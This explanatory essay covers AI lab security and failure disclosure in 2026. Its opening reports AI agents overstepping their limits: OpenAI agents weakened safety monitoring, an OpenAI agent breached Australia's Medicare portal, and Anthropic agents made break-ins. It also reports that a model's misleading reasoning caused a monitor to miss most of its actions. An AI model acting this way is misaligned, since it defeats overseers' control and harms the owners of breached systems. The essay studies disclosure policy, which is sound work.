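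One could object that the word "hostile" assumes intent. ABC News reported in October 2026 on two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. A security team that called them disloyal would be claiming more than OpenAI knew.

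Nadella's version largely avoids this problem because it includes insiders who make honest mistakes. Limits on access do not depend on motive either, since they can prevent an agent from changing the monitoring whether it would act out of malice or zeal.

The same goes for the security habit of checking what insiders say about themselves. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, so the monitor would have needed the same caution even if the model was honest.

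Assuming intent does more damage after an incident. Investigators who suspect a disloyal employee look for a motive and remove the culprit. If a lab likewise withdraws a model but keeps the training that made it reckless, the next model may well behave the same way.

Labs can also study a model's motives by putting it back in the same situation and changing one thing, which nuclear plants cannot do with people. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 by varying when it was reminded to leave alone any system outside the exercise. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue. That would be a fault to correct in training, and a reason to limit the model's access until the training works.

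## How open should an AI lab be about its failures?

When an AI lab finds a fault in a model or in its defences, it has to decide whom to tell. A full account lets other labs look for the same fault and lets outsiders judge the danger, but it may also help a thief, a saboteur or a competitor. The three broad positions are to run labs like secured sites, to put open reporting first, or to sort each piece of information by how it could be used.

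### Lock down, speak out or sort

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for tighter security at AI labs in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected Chinese intelligence to target the weights of advanced models and the "algorithmic secrets" used to build them, and thought labs guarded both about as well as an ordinary startup would. In his estimate, only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet them, separate them into groups and monitor them. For the most capable models, he wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and several people's approval before any code runs. He also thought security would help safety, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could use some of that lead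 to make its models safer.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compared labs to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". Arnold, who has written books on the harm government secrecy does, would scale the secrecy to the risk. Developers of low-risk models would disclose a minimum. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, while the state enforced secrecy around weights and new methods. The government would classify the models and methods themselves, and vet the staff, only for high-risk models.

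Neither writer gives much reason to hide a failure itself. A report that a model lied to its user reveals no weights and usually no method. But restricting access to a method to protect it also limits who can notice that something is wrong with it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, prioritised open reporting in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that AI companies know far more about their systems' risks than anyone else but have only weak duties to share what they know. Staff could disclose the risks themselves, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. OpenAI had gone further than most employers. Departing employees stood to lose all their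 vested equity if they criticised the company, according to a letter to its chief executive from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it would drop those terms.

The signatories asked companies to allow criticism, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not retaliate against people who go public after other processes fail. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once it exists. One signatory, Saunders (2024), told a US Senate committee that labs must share the results of safety tests, because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own.

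In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) added a scientific argument for openness. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot debate it and the standard never develops.

The third position treats a failure as several pieces of information with different uses. Software companies already do something similar. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days. Applied to a lab, the rule might look like this:

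| Information | Who could exploit it? | Who should get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reckless or deceptive behaviour | Few people | Anyone it harmed, then the public |
| An open gap in a filter or monitor | Attackers, and possibly a model | Repair staff and vetted reviewers; the public after the repair |
| The training method behind a fault | Rival labs and states | Vetted reviewers; other labs get the lesson without the recipe |
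| Weights and login details | Anyone who obtains them | Only people and systems that need them |

The second row includes models because developers train them on public text. A detailed public guide to evading a monitor could end up in the training data of the next model that the monitor is used on.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach and its "tents"

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

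OpenAI could have announced that someone had read its internal forum and left out how he got in. This would have told attackers almost nothing useful, and it would have given other labs a reason to check what their own staff were writing in chat. OpenAI's executives based their decision about disclosure on whether the theft had hurt customers or national security. A nuclear operator that took its safety culture seriously would also have asked who else might have the same weakness.

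Aschenbrenner later sent some of OpenAI's board members a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the company's human resources department gave him a warning over the memo. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he said he heard then that the memo was a major reason. The official reason was leaking. He said the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI told the Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined.

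Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the best-known advocate of secrecy at AI labs says he got into trouble for reporting a security weakness to the board. Security culture needs this kind of openness too, and a warning to the board reveals the weakness to very few people.

By 2025 OpenAI had become much stricter. That July, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced "tents", groups of employees cleared to discuss a particular project. People working on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before talking about it in a shared office. Some staff found that this compartmentalisation made it hard to work across teams, and one told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". Access later became more finely graded, so that people could learn about the parts they needed.

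Information "tents", which restrict knowledge of a project to approved staff, make sense for a training method that a rival state could copy. They become dangerous when they exclude someone who would recognise a hazard, as happened when Japan's nuclear regulator didn't share the American emergency measures with TEPCO's engineers. A lab could reduce this danger by including a safety researcher in every tent and allowing them to warn people outside it.

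### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the three positions supports that delay. Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy concerns weights and methods, and a private call to Canberra would have exposed neither. The owner of a breached system needs to know first, because only the owner can work out what the intruder saw and close the way in. If OpenAI knew in June, it kept the news from the people who most needed it. If it found out much later, the failure was in detection, and the remedy is to search its own records better.

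OpenAI did become more open afterwards. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Such disclosure can spread quickly. In July, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records.

Preparing for outside review also helped. While collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

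### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR, using the internal version. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

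This is close to what the third position recommends. Readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but the examples, which might have shown someone how to get past it, stayed private. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. But someone who read only the public report would have come away too confident.

About two weeks later, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that they depended on redacted material, and list what it could and could not discuss.

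Protecting a commercial lead is a different reason for secrecy from stopping an attacker, though the two overlap if the competitor is a hostile state. It also gives a lab much more to hide. Some of what differed between the private and public reports would have been little use to a competitor. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The public report therefore gave Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models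 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and they work in a building that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The reviews published since then contain findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, so the social ties have not made METR a mouthpiece. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can report a problem but cannot make anyone fix it.

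### California's attempt to sort by law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law combines all three positions:

- Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office has to publish an annual summary that identifies no company.
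- Companies may not retaliate against staff responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers also need an anonymous internal channel, and have to tell the person who used it each month what they are doing about the concern.
- Companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

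The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little money to a large lab, so the law probably relies more on fear of embarrassment than on the penalties.

SB 53's main weakness is its definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's break-ins would probably not qualify. Nuclear operators learn much of what they know from events in which nobody was hurt, but SB 53 lets AI companies decide whether to report most such events. The law's computing threshold could also miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing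 power.

The law's future depends partly on Congress. If it replaces state rules, the federal text will determine whether the incident reports and whistleblower protections survive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. It also discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

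### What labs could borrow

Laws against retaliation protect people who report their employer, while the nuclear industry's practice of non-punitive reporting protects people who report their own mistakes, such as an engineer who realises that she left a test connected to the internet. AI labs have made more visible progress on protecting people who report their employer. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and under the EU code, companies should not retaliate. In its account of its break-ins, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between two firms rather than blaming an individual. That is a good sign, but outsiders cannot see how managers treat the people involved.

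Labs could also name one executive to settle conflicts between safety and security, as INSAG's single management structure would require at a nuclear plant. The nearest equivalents are Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy, and the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. Both cover safety and security, but a board committee is too remote to decide within a week whether a researcher may read a file. The executive would need to hear appeals from staff and answer within days, and to have people inside each project who raise cases that outsiders don't know about.

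Letting vetted reviewers see restricted material has advanced furthest of these practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require some redactions. A stronger arrangement would let an outside arbiter, acceptable to both sides, rule on any redactions that METR disputes.

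Labs now sometimes give reasons for restrictions, as Anthropic did in November and as SB 53 requires for certain documents. An expiry date would also prompt a later review. A restriction on information about an open gap in a filter could end when the gap is repaired, and one on a training method could end after a year unless a reviewer renewed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, noted that the company had disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Publishing such a gap while it is open helps people who want chemical or biological weapons. Once it is closed, secrecy mostly protects the lab's reputation. If the American regulator had put an expiry date on the secrecy about its emergency measures for reactors, someone would have had to ask before 2011 whether plants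 abroad should have them.

AI firms share information about near misses unevenly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders see little of what they share. METR, which evaluates AI models, has been more public. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes how attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. In May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed that the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but published anyway so that others could see what such attacks look like.

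### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy note that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private firms lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond. Hatz replied that a comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and bolder ideas, and that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

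The works she reviewed disagree about secrecy. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear fission, and one study found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Another concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas escape, leaving little time for last-minute safety work. According to a third, secrecy damages an organisation's deliberation and the trust it needs to cooperate with others. This history weakens the hope that secrecy will give a lab years to make its models safe. It is weaker evidence about whether a lab can protect its model weights, which are too large for a spy to memorise.

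Nuclear practice may be too relaxed for protecting model weights. When police recover stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it, but a lab that finds a stolen copy of its weights cannot know how many others exist. Hatz noted that the spread of released weights has no direct nuclear parallel. This is a reason to guard weights very tightly, but not to treat reports about a model's behaviour the same way.

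Labs are also research organisations. A plant operator can call a departure from procedure an error, but a researcher training a new kind of model often has no procedure to compare against and may not recognise a near miss until months later. One of the works in Hatz's review suggests that developers should decide in advance which events they will report, which would at least stop them from choosing the criteria after an embarrassing event.

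*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that a regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement, and that security has more gaps where any of these is weak. Of these, METR's work at Anthropic provides checks but no enforcement, while SB 53 has requirements and fines but no routine inspections. RAND's strictest option for AI, meant to withstand attacks by foreign states, would add inspections and test break-ins by the government. It also includes incident reports, whistleblower protection and public disclosure of firms that break the rules, so even this option would rely on people reporting problems. It would put a heavier burden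 on companies, and all four of RAND's options are still proposals.

Nuclear regulators had decades of reports to learn from. California's first summary of AI incidents is not due until 2027, and it may contain very little because the law defines incidents narrowly.
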